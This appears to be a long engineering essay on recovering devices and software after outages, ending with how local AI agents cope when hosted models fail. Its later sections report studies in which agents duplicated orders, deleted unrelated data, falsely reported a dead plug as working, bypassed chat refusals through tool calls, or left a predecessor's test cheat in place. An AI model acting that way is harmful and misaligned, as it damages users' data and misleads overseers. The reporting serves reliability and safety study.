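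A program shouldn't crash over data it can work without. Claude Code didn't need release notes to edit a file, so it could have skipped an unreadable heading. A music app can play songs without Facebook's configuration, although someone who signs in through Facebook may need it. Each program should have a short list of the data it can't start without, and use built-in defaults for everything else. In November 2026, Anthropic added a setting that stops Claude Code from downloading feature flags, which switch functions on or off remotely, and makes it use built-in values. The setting only helps users who know about it, so an automatic fallback would be better. Programs shouldn't fall back on defaults for data that restricts what someone may do, such as an office door's list of valid passes.

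Releasing a file in stages limits the damage from mistakes that validation misses. Suppose a million installations each download a file once a day, at evenly spread times, and the vendor takes an hour to notice a fault and withdraw the file. About 42,000 installations would receive it, or only about 420 if the vendor had first offered it to 1% of all installations. But a small first stage can miss a rare fault. If the file crashes one installation in 1,000, the chance of any crash among those 420 is only about 34%. After a full day, all 10,000 installations in the first stage will have tried the file and a crash is almost certain, so the first stage should last at least one full download cycle. Staging also requires a server that can send different files to different installations, which a single public changelog doesn't allow.

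Installations that fail anyway need a repair route that doesn't depend on whatever has broken. A small separate updater can run even when the main program crashes at startup, and it should have its own certificate with a different expiry date. Anthropic (2026) describes a partial example, in which an organisation can require a certain range of Claude Code versions. A copy outside that range won't start, but its update, install and diagnostic commands still work. Mozilla also concluded that people should be able to receive urgent repairs without agreeing to telemetry or experiments. More frequent checks bring repairs sooner. Mozilla's other update system checked every 12 hours rather than every six, so the average wait would have been six hours instead of three.

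The vendor should also list every certificate, licence and key that can expire, and what the product does when each one does. Mozilla called these "potential time bombs" and planned an inventory of them. An inventory alone would not have prevented the Firefox failure, because the people who knew the expiry date misunderstood its effect. Saint-Andre and Miller recommend setting the clocks forward on some test machines, which would have exposed the mistake in time to correct it. They also noted that the certificate Mozilla issued that night would expire in 2025.

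How far ahead to set the clock depends on how long a repair takes to reach the slowest installations. A heater in a holiday cottage may be switched off from September to June, so it needs a replacement certificate at least nine months before the old one expires. Some units will sit in a warehouse even longer, so the updater should be able to fetch a new certificate after the old one expires, if it can still verify the vendor's signature another way.

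Another option is to make expiry matter less. Saint-Andre and Miller ask whether it would be enough for a certificate to have been valid when Mozilla signed the add-on. A safe ad blocker doesn't become dangerous when its certificate expires, and Mozilla could still block malicious add-ons by name. But someone who steals an old signing key could backdate a new signature, so the program would need trustworthy evidence of when the add-on was signed. A simpler compromise would be to keep running add-ons that have already passed the check and apply the expiry date only to new ones.

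| Step | Claude Code | Facebook SDK | Firefox | Chromecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validate data | Would have stopped it | Would have stopped it | No effect without a future-date test | No effect without a future-date test |
| Keep a last-known-good copy | Would have stopped it for existing users | Probably the same | No effect: the good copy expired | No effect: the good copy expired |
| Skip non-essential data | Would have stopped it | Would have kept most functions working | No effect | No effect |
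| Release in stages | Fewer crashes | Fewer crashes | No effect | No effect |
| Independent repair route | Little effect: the edit was enough | Little effect: the server change was enough | Faster repair for people without Studies | Already worked, except after a reset |
| Track and test expiry dates | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | Would have stopped it | Would have stopped it, given time to update devices |

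A small company that can't do all of this at once should start with two tests. It can open each new data file with the oldest version of the program still in use, and run one ordinary installation with its clock set several months ahead. Together, these tests could have caught all four faults before customers did, and each needs little more than a spare machine.

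## Bringing installations back without new harm

When a vendor's servers recover, its devices reconnect with retries, unfinished jobs and stored records that may no longer match the server's. Restoring the service can therefore do harm that the outage didn't. Devices may all reconnect at once and overload the servers again. The servers may deliver commands that owners gave an hour earlier and no longer want. Some devices also stay broken until someone resets them. All of this happened in two outages, one at the 3D printer maker Bambu Lab and one at the home camera maker Wyze.

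### Bambu Lab, 15 August 2023

A 3D printer builds an object from melted plastic on a flat plate, and someone has to remove the object before the next job. Owners of Bambu Lab's printers can use a program called Bambu Studio to send jobs through the company's cloud. On 15 August 2023, that cloud failed from 10:03 to 11:10 UTC and again from 12:11 to 12:23, and some printers then started a job with nobody there.

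Bambu Lab's *Update for Cloud Downtime* (2023) traces the trouble to the software that carried messages between the cloud and the printers. One of its two connections timed out. The software normally reconnects by itself, and this time it reported that it had, but the connection was still dead. Commands to start printing piled up until the software detected a second failure, reconnected properly and sent them all. Any printer that was idle when its command arrived began to print.

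Retries made things worse because Bambu Studio repeated a print request immediately after reaching the cloud, and the accumulated requests overloaded the service.

Bambu Lab's first account, *Initial Investigation in the Bambu Cloud Temporary Outage* (2023), gives a somewhat different sequence. Printers received their jobs, but their confirmations never reached the cloud, so the cloud listed finished jobs as undone and sent them again. Some confused owners had also resent jobs by hand. Bambu Lab called this an assumption, and its later account doesn't mention lost confirmations. But the first account better explains why some owners found "a second copy of a previous print", as TechRadar's *Did your 3D printer start printing all on its own?* (2023) reports. A command delayed in a queue would have produced one late copy, unless the owner had sent the job twice. Delayed commands and lost confirmations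 may both have occurred.

An idle printer can still have an object on its plate, and TechRadar reported that some printers damaged themselves by trying to print on top of one. Bambu Lab did not say in either account how many printers were damaged. It offered repairs, spare parts and replacement plastic after the outage, which lasted 79 minutes in total.

The main remedy was to check the age of each print command and have the printer discard any that were too old. Bambu Lab had added part of this check to its servers within three days, but the printers also needed new firmware. The company promised that its X1 printers would scan the plate with a laser sensor before every print, and that its P1 printers, which lack the sensor, would ask the owner to confirm that the plate was clear. Owners can turn either check off. The company also promised that all models would monitor their heaters and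 switch them off if they detected a fault, and that it would add more functions for printing over the local network.

The printer should check a command's age just before heating up, because an earlier check can go out of date. That happened in the AWS disruption of October 2025. According to AWS, a program that updates the database's internet addresses confirmed that its plan was newer than the one in use, then ran into unusually long delays. By the time it applied the plan, another program had installed a much newer one, which the old plan overwrote.

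An age check also misses duplicates, since a job that Bambu Studio sends twice within ten seconds passes both times. The Amazon Builders' Library article *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* recommends making such requests *idempotent*, so that repeating one has no further effect. For example, each job can carry a unique number, and the printer can ignore any job whose number it has already received. But if the owner presses "print" again, the program may issue a new number, and then only the plate check would protect the printer.

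### Wyze, 16 February 2024

A problem at AWS took Wyze's cameras offline for several hours on a Friday morning. On its forum, Wyze acknowledged reports of offline devices at 6:31 AM Pacific time. At 10:07 it wrote that devices were starting to recover and that it was still investigating a problem with the Events tab, where the app lists recordings.

Wyze's *Update on Investigation of 2/16/24 Security Issue* (2024) explains that the cameras came back online all at once and put an unprecedented load on a recently added third-party caching library. The library mixed up device and user IDs and connected some data to the wrong accounts. About 13,000 people received thumbnail images from cameras that weren't theirs, and 1,504 of them tapped on one. Most taps only enlarged the picture, but some could have opened a video. Wyze shut off the Events tab as soon as users reported the mix-up.

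Wyze hasn't explained how heavy load led to mixed-up identifiers. Faults like this often arise when two tasks use the same memory at the same time, which may almost never happen under light load. The library returned wrong results when an error message would have been much safer. Keeping a camera offline for another hour is a nuisance, but Wyze can't undo a stranger's seeing inside someone's home.

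Wyze added another check before it connects a user to a video. It also stopped using the cache to look up who owns a camera until it finds a thoroughly stress-tested library. Ownership lookups now go straight to the underlying records, so the next mass reconnection will load those more heavily. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) describes a database that can handle 300 requests a second. A cache that answers 90% of requests lets it serve 3,000, but if the cache fails, the database can get ten times what it can handle. Bypassing the cache is still the right choice for a privacy check, but it makes spreading out the reconnections more important.

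Some users still had devices offline more than 24 hours later, when Wyze regarded the outage as resolved, according to Notebookcheck's *Wyze cameras slowly recovering from a widespread service outage*. In a forum thread, Wyze's *Service Advisory 02/16/2024* (2024), one owner had four working cameras and a fifth that wouldn't connect even after being unplugged several times. The app listed the fifth camera with a firmware version that the owner was sure it hadn't had before. The camera may have had the wrong software, or the cloud may just have had the wrong record. A volunteer passed such reports to Wyze, but a few posts can't show how many cameras were affected.

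Wyze advised customers who still had trouble to restart their devices, according to Vumetric's *Wyze investigating 'security issue' amid ongoing outage* (2024). A restart may help an individual camera, but it adds to the load on the servers. When Yadav and colleagues restarted their test devices one at a time, the devices produced as much traffic in five minutes as they had in the hour after an earlier internet outage. A vendor should therefore wait until the surge in traffic has passed before suggesting a restart.

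### Two million devices and one server

Engineers knew about reconnection surges long before smart cameras. In *Requirements for Management of Overload in the Session Initiation Protocol*, Rosenberg (2008) calls them "avalanche restart" and describes a power cut in Manhattan. When the power returns, every internet phone in the area starts up and registers with its server at once.

Suppose a vendor has two million devices, and each one retries every 10 seconds while the service is down. When the service returns, it receives 2,000,000 / 10 = 200,000 requests a second. If it can handle 5,000 a second and ordinary use takes 1,000 of those, 4,000 are left for the retries. Answering every device once then takes at least 2,000,000 / 4,000 = 500 seconds, or just over eight minutes.

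That minimum assumes each device needs only one successful request and refusing a request takes the server no work. If a refusal takes even a fortieth of the work of a full answer, refusing 200,000 requests a second uses all of the server's capacity of 5,000 full answers a second, and no device gets an answer. Ordinary users suffer too, because their 1,000 requests are mixed in with the 200,000 others.

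If each device instead waits for a random time between zero and 20 minutes before reconnecting, the devices add 2,000,000 / 1,200 = 1,667 requests a second. With the ordinary load, the total is 2,667 requests a second, a little over half the capacity, but the devices wait an average of 10 minutes.

| How the devices return | Their requests per second | Total load as a share of capacity |
|---|---|---|
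| Retry every 10 seconds | 200,000 | 40 times |
| One request each, spread over 500 seconds | 4,000 | 100% |
| One request each, spread over 20 minutes | 1,667 | 53% |
| 40 requests each, spread over 20 minutes | 66,667 | 14 times |

The last row uses the 40 requests that the Marlow thermostat made in its first minute back online. A vendor that counted devices instead of requests would choose far too short a window. Even using all the spare capacity, those devices would need 20,000 seconds, or more than five and a half hours, to reconnect. Cutting the requests per reconnection may be easier than asking owners to wait that long.

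The right window also grows as more devices are sold, so one fixed in the firmware will eventually be too short. *A Mechanism for Session Initiation Protocol (SIP) Avalanche Restart Overload Control*, an expired proposal to the IETF, the internet's main standards body, proposes that the server estimate during normal operation how long a mass restart should take and include that figure in its ordinary replies. Each phone saves the latest figure and uses it to delay its first attempt after a restart, so the server doesn't have to send any instructions while it is overloaded.

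### Growing intervals and random delays

The length of an outage is unpredictable, so engineers usually use *exponential backoff*, which makes a device wait longer after each failed attempt to reconnect. If the wait starts at 10 seconds and doubles each time, then after seven attempts (about 21 minutes) the next wait would exceed 20 minutes. A cap keeps the interval at 20 minutes from then on.

Backoff alone doesn't spread the devices out, because those that lost the connection in the same second will double their waits in step and return together. The usual remedy is *jitter*, a random amount of time added to each wait. Amazon noted in a 2023 update to *Exponential Backoff And Jitter* (Brooker, 2015) that most of its client libraries now support both backoff and jitter.

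Brooker (2022), in *What is Backoff For?*, argues that backoff, or waiting longer between retries, helps with a long overload only if it reduces the total work. It helps with a thermostat that has to register before it does anything else, because the thermostat sends fewer requests when it waits longer. It doesn't reduce requests from owners who keep opening the app to see if the heating works, because each visit is a new request and the next owner doesn't know that others have held back. A vendor has to limit those requests at the server or give owners less reason to make them, for instance by providing an accurate status page.

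Retries can also multiply inside the vendor's cloud. Amazon Builders' Library describes a request that passes through five layers of services, each of which tries three times. A failing database at the bottom then gets 3⁵ = 243 times its normal load. Amazon generally advises retrying in only one layer. Since 2016, its client library has also given each program an allowance of retries. A program that uses up its allowance can retry only at a fixed, slow rate.

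### When an overload outlasts its cause

Enough retries can keep a server overloaded after the original surge ends. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson and colleagues, 2021) named this a *metastable failure*. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025) simulates a small example. A server handles 10 requests a second on average and normally receives 9.5. Clients wait 9 seconds for an answer and retry up to three times. The load rises to 20 requests a second for 200 seconds and then returns to 9.5, but the queue is still full 600 seconds later.

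The cause is the 9-second limit. With about 100 requests in the queue, a new one waits around 10 seconds, so its client gives up and sends another copy. The server still works through the first copy, whose answer is now useless, so it is fully busy but does almost no useful work. Without retries, the queue would shrink by about half a request a second and empty in a few minutes. In another simulation, Alvaro and colleagues cut arrivals after the spike to 8 a second, and the server recovered quickly.

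Huang and colleagues produced the same effect in a real database with three copies, under a constant load of about 6,200 requests a second. They cut the main copy's processing power by 80% for 10 seconds. Retries tripled the number of attempts to about 20,000 a second, and successful requests fell by about 90%. The database had not recovered when the run ended, several minutes after they restored full processing power. It did recover when they shortened the cut to 9 seconds or reduced it to 78%. A vendor whose system passes one such test may therefore still be very close to failure, and should repeat the test with longer and deeper cuts.

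They also collected 21 such failures from public incident reports. Retries sustained more than half of them, and engineers ended more than half by reducing the load, for example by dropping requests. However, the researchers used signs like these to select the incidents, which partly explains the proportions. The outages with a known duration lasted from under an hour to three days.

Researchers disagree somewhat about the best cure. In *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) simulate a server that can handle 35 requests per time step and normally gets 30, with clients that retry every four steps. Exponential backoff eliminates the failure, but merely limiting the number of retries does not. They prefer to have the server answer first attempts before retries, which avoids the extra waiting that backoff causes. Brooker's simulations found that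 backoff made almost no difference with a very large number of clients. The results probably differ because the simulated overloads do. In Farahbakhsh and colleagues' example, the first attempts alone fit within the server's capacity, so delaying the retries lets it catch up. Brooker simulated a long-running overload, in which postponed work just arrives later.

This can account for much of an outage, as the AWS disruption shows. The database was reachable again at 2:25 AM, two hours and 37 minutes after it failed. The system that manages AWS's physical servers then had to renew its link with each one, but there were so many servers that attempts timed out before they finished and went back into the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 AM engineers limited incoming work and began restarting parts of the system to clear the queues, and by 5:28 AM all the links were back.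 Engineers began to relax the limits at 11:23 AM, and this part of AWS was back to normal at 1:50 PM, more than 11 hours after they repaired the original fault.

Google had a similar problem in June 2025. As its servers restarted in one large region, they overloaded a database they all needed, and recovery there took up to about two hours and 40 minutes, according to Google's report as reproduced by Ventrata. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up* (2025) quotes an acknowledgement that the restarting service lacked randomised backoff. Even a company with Google's experience can leave backoff out of a program that rarely restarts everywhere at once.

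### A restoration checklist

The first two steps below need work on the devices long before an outage. The others are for the day itself.

1. Expire old commands. Each command should include the time when the owner gave it and how long it stays valid. An unlock command might last 30 seconds and a print job five minutes. A retry has to keep the original time, or an hour-old command will look new. Before reconnecting anything, engineers should delete the expired commands from the queues, and each device should check again before it acts. A device that has lost its clock can't make that check, so it should ask the owner before doing anything that could cause harm.

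2. Make repeated commands harmless. "Set the heating to 20 °C" is safe to send twice, but "one degree warmer" isn't. A feeder can receive "the 18:00 meal for 12 August" instead of "dispense one portion", and refuse to serve the same meal again. The device has to record what it has done in storage that survives a restart. (A local AI agent that resumes an interrupted task needs a similar record.)

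3. Admit devices gradually. With two million devices, the vendor could start with 20,000 and look at what they receive as well as how fast they receive it. If Wyze had compared a sample of thumbnails with the accounts they went to, it might have found the mix-up before most cameras returned. The server can tell the remaining devices how long to wait. Rosenberg notes that this works well with many small clients, because the server can turn away some and admit others. With only a few large clients, the load tends to swing between too much and too little.

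4. Label retries, so that the server can put new requests first and engineers can see what is happening. Cloudflare (2025) lacked such labels on 12 September 2025, when restarting a service made every customer's open control panel sign in again at once. Engineers saw the traffic rise but couldn't easily tell retries from new requests. A bug in the control panel was in fact sending the same new request over and over.

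5. Declare recovery from what the devices do. In the same outage, Cloudflare's service began to report itself healthy while the control panel was still failing, and a fix that engineers then tried made things worse. Petlibro also announced its recovery too early. A better measure is the share of devices that have completed a real function since the restart, such as following a schedule change or uploading a recording.

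As a last step, the vendor should compare the devices that have worked since the outage with those that were online just before it. A count of all registered devices would include some that their owners switched off months ago. If 1.9 million were online just before the outage and 1.84 million of them have worked since, the other 60,000 may need local repair. The vendor knows which accounts those devices belong to, so it can send the owners instructions in batches, starting with owners of devices that heat, feed or lock something.

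## When a local AI agent loses its hosted model

A printer that gets the same job twice can ignore the second copy by checking the job's number. Repeated jobs are harder to detect with an AI agent, because after an interruption the hosted model may write a different instruction for the same job. The agent also changes files and accounts as it works, so an outage can leave its user with a half-finished task as well as a program that doesn't respond.

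### One action, step by step

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to convert 100 configuration files to a new format. For each file, the agent sends a request to the hosted model, receives a reply, runs a command locally and gets the result. Each new request includes the whole conversation so far.

The connection can fail at any point in this cycle:

| When the connection fails | The file | What the program should do |
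|---|---|---|
| Before the request arrives | Unchanged | Send the request again |
| While the model is working | Unchanged | Send it again, though the new reply may differ |
| Partway through the reply | Unchanged, if the program waits for a complete command | Discard the fragment and send the request again |
| While the command is running | Probably converted, because the command runs locally | Let the command finish and save its result |
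| Before the result reaches the model | Converted | Send the saved result |

The last two cases cause the most trouble. A local command doesn't need the model, so it can finish converting file 61 during the outage. If the user then closes the program before the result is saved, the conversation ends with an instruction to convert file 61 and no record that the command ran. After the restart, the model will probably issue the instruction again. Running the command twice is harmless if it writes the file's complete new text, but not if it adds a line at the top or converts every price from pounds to pence.

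### Sixty files out of a hundred

If the outage begins just after file 60, each file is intact, but the application that reads them may expect all 100 to have the same format. It worked before the migration and would have worked after it, but it may not start with 60 files in the new format and 40 in the old. This residual damage lasts until somebody resumes the task, even if the model comes back sooner.

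The agent can avoid most of this by working on a copy of the folder. Once all 100 files pass their tests, the program replaces the original folder with the copy in a single step. If the outage comes at file 60, the application still has its old files and keeps running.

The agent also needs to save its progress in small steps. *Safe to Resume?*, a 2026 study of 12 systems for saving and restoring agents, explains that LangGraph, a framework for building agents, keeps the state from before a saved checkpoint and reruns every later step, including calls to models and tools. If a developer made the whole migration one step, the agent would start again at file 1, even though it had already converted 60 files. With one step per file, it would repeat at most one file.

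Repeating work can be risky even for a model that can see what went wrong. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, studied recorded runs in AppWorld, a set of simulated shopping, mail, payment and other apps. They looked for cases in which an agent's code failed after making at least one change, and the agent then rewrote the code and carried on. They replayed 200 cases and compared the apps' databases before and after. In 30 of the 143 cases with a confirmed partial change and a clear outcome, the recovery did harm that remained at the end of the run. After weighting for how they drew the sample, they estimated the rate at about 25%, with a 95% interval of 16% to 34%.

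Twenty of the 30 recoveries duplicated something, such as an order. Four deleted data unrelated to the task, and six made a wrong new change, such as buying a product nobody had asked for. A simple check for repeated calls caught 75% of the duplications but only 41% of all the harm.

This rate may not carry over to outages. The agents' own code errors caused the failures, and code that failed once may be harder to resume than code that was working when the model became unavailable. The sample also consists mostly of old or small models, and one of them, gpt-oss-20b, accounts for more than half of the 143 cases. But an agent that resumes after an outage has the same basic problem. Some of its work is done, and the model has to write the next instruction from an incomplete record.

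Job numbers, or labels that identify each operation, help only if the right part of the system assigns them. In a pilot with 17 cases and one local model, Trofimov and Novikov had the model assign the labels so that the program could refuse duplicates. Six recoveries did harm without the labels and five with them. When the program also blocked every unlabelled change, seven did harm. The model often gave a repeated operation a new label, so the program did not detect the duplicate. The program could have compared the content of each call instead, but that would also have blocked some necessary repeats, such as putting a product back in a cart that the agent had emptied.

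A file migration is easier because the program can list the jobs in advance. Before it starts, it can save each original file with a fingerprint, a short code computed from the file's contents. It always converts from the saved original, so converting file 61 twice can't apply the same change twice. After an outage, an ordinary script sorts all 100 files into converted, unconverted and damaged, and compares fingerprints to find any that the programmer edited while waiting. The agent continues only after these checks. At the end, the program tests all 100 files together in case the model handled the last 40 differently from the first 60.

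The script should inspect the files themselves because a crash can make a progress log wrong. If the program logs "file 61 done" before it saves the file, a crash between the two steps can leave an entry for work that never happened. Saving the file first can leave finished work without an entry.

None of this can recall an email that has already been sent. If the agent also notified a colleague about each converted file, the program has to check the mail service to see which messages were sent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) compares several new recovery systems for agents, including one that records how to undo each remote change, and finds that all of them still have to reconcile effects that have reached outside services.

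### The Claude outages of 2026

An outage at Anthropic on 29 September 2026 affected running agents differently from those that people were trying to start. Errors began at 14:00 UTC, according to Anthropic's *Elevated errors on claude.ai, Claude Code, Claude Cowork and the Claude API* (2026). The company mitigated them at 14:36, and existing conversations mostly worked again. But a second fault stopped many users from signing in, uploading files or starting new sessions of the agents Claude Code and Claude Cowork.

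At 14:21 Anthropic told users that they might have to sign in again and that retrying might work. At 15:00 it asked anyone who was signed in not to sign out, but its next notice gave the time of recovery as 14:59, a minute before that request. *Is Claude down for you?* (Schenck, 2026) was still repeating the request at 15:08. It would have been useful half an hour earlier, because a programmer whose migration had stopped at file 60 could probably have continued at 14:36 by leaving the session open, while one who had closed it and tried to start another might have had to wait until 14:59.

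Anthropic also warned that some messages sent during that hour might not have been saved. If an agent's only history is on the provider's servers, such an outage could leave the user with a changed file and no record of the instruction that changed it. The local program should therefore save each reply before acting on it.

Pingoru's *Claude API Outage History* preserves the full timeline, which confirms that users were affected for 59 minutes but gives no cause for either fault.

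Another sign-in failure began on the morning of 13 November. Anthropic's *Elevated errors on claude.ai, Claude Code, and platform.claude.com* (2026) first reported it at 09:58 UTC. *Claude AI outage resolved* (Kapoor, 2026) reports that Anthropic rated it a major outage for the Claude website and a partial one for Claude Code, then deployed a fix and marked it resolved. Kapoor attributes the outage to authentication failures but doesn't explain what caused them. A separate fault that day disrupted the API, which other companies' programs use to reach the model. *Anthropic’s Claude is experiencing a widespread outage, causing elevated errors* (McNeal, 2026) reported that the API was recovering but that errors might return.

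Anthropic did explain two earlier failures. On 11 March, routine maintenance made its main application database very slow for almost three hours, according to *Incident History*, a copy of Anthropic's status record. Claude Code users couldn't sign in or refresh an existing sign-in. API traffic was unaffected, so an agent that used an API key (a long-lived credential that needs no sign-in page) could have kept working. On 26 and 27 March, a slow internal network disrupted two models, and engineers moved the work to healthy machines, according to Pingoru's *Anthropic incident* (2026).

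But a spare API key doesn't protect against every sign-in failure. On 28 April, another incident recorded by Pingoru caused 78 minutes of authentication errors for both the API and Claude Code.

### How often models are unavailable

Outage trackers can help compare providers, but their totals need checking. Pingoru lists 104 Claude API outages with 40 hours 9 minutes of total downtime. The 25 most recent incidents, from 26 July to 1 October 2026, add up to 39 hours 55 minutes, so the total can't be right for all 104. Pingoru also averages the 104 incidents over two years, which gives 4.3 a month, but its count starts on 18 March 2026. Over the six and a half months it covers, the average is about 16 a month.

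The individual entries, which are more useful, cover 25 incidents in 68 days, or one every 2.7 days, with a median length of 79 minutes. If each one had stopped the API completely, Claude would have been down 2.4% of the time. The true share must be much lower, because 15 notices named only particular models and one concerned connections to Google's apps. Another covered delays in crediting payments, which made some requests fail as though the customer had run out of money.

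The listed durations run from the first notice to the closing one, so they can differ considerably from what users experienced. The 29 September incident is listed as 2 hours 5 minutes, but the trouble lasted 59 minutes. On 11 September, errors lasted from 13:57 to 14:20 UTC, but the first notice appeared at 14:19, so an agent relying on the status page would have learned about the outage a minute before it ended.

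Other trackers count incidents differently. Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) records an incident of almost three hours on 3 September that is missing from Pingoru's list. IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 14 November 2026* (2026) lists a 115-hour incident that began with trouble signing up through Apple on an iPhone. The tracker merged this problem with several unrelated faults, including some model errors that were fixed in 13 minutes.

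Long tasks are much more likely than short ones to run into an incident. If incidents arrive at random, at an average of one every 65 hours, the chance that one begins during a task of T hours is 1 − e^(−T/65). That is about 0.25% for a ten-minute task and 12% for an eight-hour one. Both figures are too high for an agent that uses a single model, since many incidents don't affect that model, but the ratio between them should hold. Saving progress carefully is therefore worth the effort for an overnight job, even if it isn't for a quick edit.

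Comparable figures for other providers are harder to find. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) finds that infrastructure was the main cause of incidents in Microsoft's services. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) sorts 156 serious incidents into failures of infrastructure, model configuration, the software that runs the model, and operations. Knowing these causes helps an engineer decide what to test, but it doesn't show which provider fails least often.

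*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) compares providers, but only those that host open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Some providers handled over a million calls with fewer than 0.3% of answers arriving slowly, while for others the share was close to 5%. The study doesn't give its threshold for "slow". A customer can get better numbers by logging every request an agent makes, with the model's name, the time and any error. A few weeks of logs would also include failures that never appear on a status page.

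### Falling back to another model

An agent that can't reach its model has several options, and each suits a different kind of outage:

| Choice | Helps when | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Wait and resume | The outage is short | The finishing time |
| Another model from the same provider | Only some models fail | Ability, but not the sign-in or network it depends on |
| Another provider's model | The whole provider fails | Ability and behaviour; another company sees the files |
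| A model on the machine | Any provider fails, or the internet does | Usually ability; someone has to maintain it |
| Fixed rules with no model | Any of the above | Only cases the designer foresaw work |

Switching to another model from the same provider would probably have helped in the 15 incidents whose reports named particular models. It would not have been a reliable fix on 23 November 2026, when Anthropic reported errors on all its main current models at once (IsAIDownNow, *Claude problems on 23 November 2026*, 2026).

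When an agent switches to another provider, its ability to continue the conversation depends on how much of it the new model receives. Pandey and Singh (2026), in *ContinuityBench*, simulated 750 such switches and asked the new model about a fact from earlier in the conversation. The model used the fact correctly 99.2% of the time when their program forwarded the whole conversation, and almost never when it forwarded only the last message.

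That contrast is less impressive than it looks, because a model can't recall a fact it wasn't sent. Pandey and Singh, whose company sells a routing service, say their baseline represents existing products that switch between providers. But they also describe LiteLLM, one of those products, as forwarding the identical request, and a request usually contains the whole conversation. The practical lesson is still sound. An agent should store its conversation locally and send all of it, because otherwise a substitute model that takes over at file 61 won't have the user's instructions.

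In a stress test with 100 conversations running at once, retries at fixed intervals could overwhelm a substitute that limited how many requests it would accept, and keep it locked. Increasingly long, randomised delays between retries solved the problem, as they do when many devices reconnect at once. In a real outage, thousands of unrelated agents may choose the same substitute at the same time. Suppose one provider handles 1,000 requests a second, and a rival handles 400 with a total capacity of 500. If the first provider fails and a fifth of its traffic switches automatically to the rival, the rival gets 600 requests a second and its own customers start seeing errors too. An operator that needs a guaranteed substitute would have to reserve capacity in advance.

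#### What changes with the model

A substitute model can restore service but perform worse. *CascadeLedger* (2026) tests systems that send easy questions to a small model and hard ones to a large one. When the large model was unavailable, the best task score fell from 0.72 to 0.66. The systems still answered more than 99% of requests, so a monitor that only counted answers would have shown almost no change.

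The gap can be much wider for an agent that has to use tools over many steps. *New Model, Old Habits* (2026) compares two sizes of the open-weight model Qwen3.5. The larger version scored 62.1 on a web shopping test, compared with 12.9 for the smaller one, and 51.8 on travel planning, compared with 14.4. The smaller model might still be adequate for renaming files, so the designer should test it on the agent's actual tasks.

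Safety behaviour may also change, and chatting with the substitute won't reliably reveal this. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) used 2,304 prompts to compare what models refused in chat with what they did when they could call tools. Some models used tool calls to carry out requests they had refused in chat. In the worst cases, they did this with 66% of the refused requests. An agent can delete files and send messages, so its owner should test a substitute with those tools connected, in a copy of the real environment.

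Switching models mid-task adds another risk, because the new model may not fix the previous one's mistakes. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) tests models on work that a weaker model has spoiled, for example by cheating on a coding test. The new model should find the problem, repair it and tell the team. Frontier models passed 81% of these takeovers, compared with 97% when they started the same tasks themselves. In many failures, the model pointed out the cheat but left it in place. This matters most when the outage ends, because the original model then takes over the substitute's work. If the program recorded which model changed each file, it could send the files the substitute changed for a separate review.

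For the file migration, it may be better to wait. Suppose a substitute makes mistakes in an extra 5% of the files compared with the usual model, or two of the remaining 40. If each mistake takes 45 minutes to find and fix, the repairs take 90 minutes, which is longer than the median incident of 79 minutes. A customer-service agent with people waiting has a much stronger reason to switch. It could let the substitute answer questions but hold refunds and deletions until the usual model, or a person, is available.

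#### Models that run at home

A model on the user's own machine can keep working when every provider is down, but it can also fail for reasons of its own. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) analyses 705 failures reported by users of open-source models, and attributes the main difficulties to software environments, settings and deployment rather than to flaws in the models. A local fallback that nobody has started for months may therefore fail when it is needed, so the agent should run a short task on it about once a week.

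Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez compared nine models as smart-home agents, including seven open models that could run without the internet. Each agent controlled simulated devices through Home Assistant, a widely used home-automation program, with more than 90 tools. They simulated a power cut with four hours' warning, one hour's warning or none. When the power returned, some devices were off, unreachable or on the wrong setting, and the agent had to restore them. The study made 810 runs, combining 15 variations, two versions of the instructions, three warning times and the nine models, all in one test home.

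With the original instructions, the open model qwen3.8-27b, which needs only about 14 GB of memory, fixed 94% of the faults. Another open model, gpt-oss-20b, fixed 37%. The hosted models gpt-5-mini and gpt-5-nano fixed 81% and 20%, so a local model isn't always the weaker choice. Both hosted models are small, though, and a current frontier model would probably do better. A program that rewrote the instructions made some results worse. With the rewritten instructions, qwen3.8-27b saved more of the car battery but met only 62% of the power demand from critical devices, down from 84%.

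The researchers sorted the agents' mistakes into six types:

- Inaction: gpt-oss-20b had four hours' warning of a power cut and reported that nothing needed fixing.
- Assumptions: gpt-oss-120b relied on its own notes instead of the device history, and left a car charger off.
- Incorrect context: deepseek-v4.1-flash applied a rule meant for the power cut after the power had returned.
- Tool navigation: gemma-4-26b-a4b kept calling a tool that didn't exist.
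- Role drift: gpt-5-nano responded to a disaster alert by drafting a software bug report.
- Safety concerns: gpt-oss-20b switched off a fridge full of food, and gpt-5-mini marked a dead plug as "online", then cited that status as proof that it was working.

The agents kept their models throughout, so the study doesn't test what happens when a model disappears. But it does give a good reason to leave the final check to a plain program. The script that inspects 100 files after an outage should read the files directly, and the agent shouldn't be able to edit the script or its results. The models also differed widely, so a homeowner can't assume that every model small enough for a home computer will be good enough. A fixed rule is better than any of them for switching off a heater at a set temperature.

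### When the model answers but has changed

An absent model is easy to detect because requests fail. A changed model still returns normal-looking answers, so the agent keeps going. If the fault appears at file 20 and nobody notices until file 60, 40 files may contain mistakes, whereas an outage would have left them untouched.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The updated model flattered users and endorsed poor ideas. Routine tests and a trial with a small group of users had looked good, although some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. Users had nothing to install because OpenAI made the fix centrally, but the fix couldn't change decisions they had already made on the model's advice.

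Anthropic's problems in August and September 2025 were harder to find because most requests still worked properly. Its account that September described three overlapping faults in the systems that run its models. One sent some requests to servers set up for much longer conversations. It affected 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at first and, after a routine change to how the company balanced traffic, 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one request go to the wrong kind of server. Another fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

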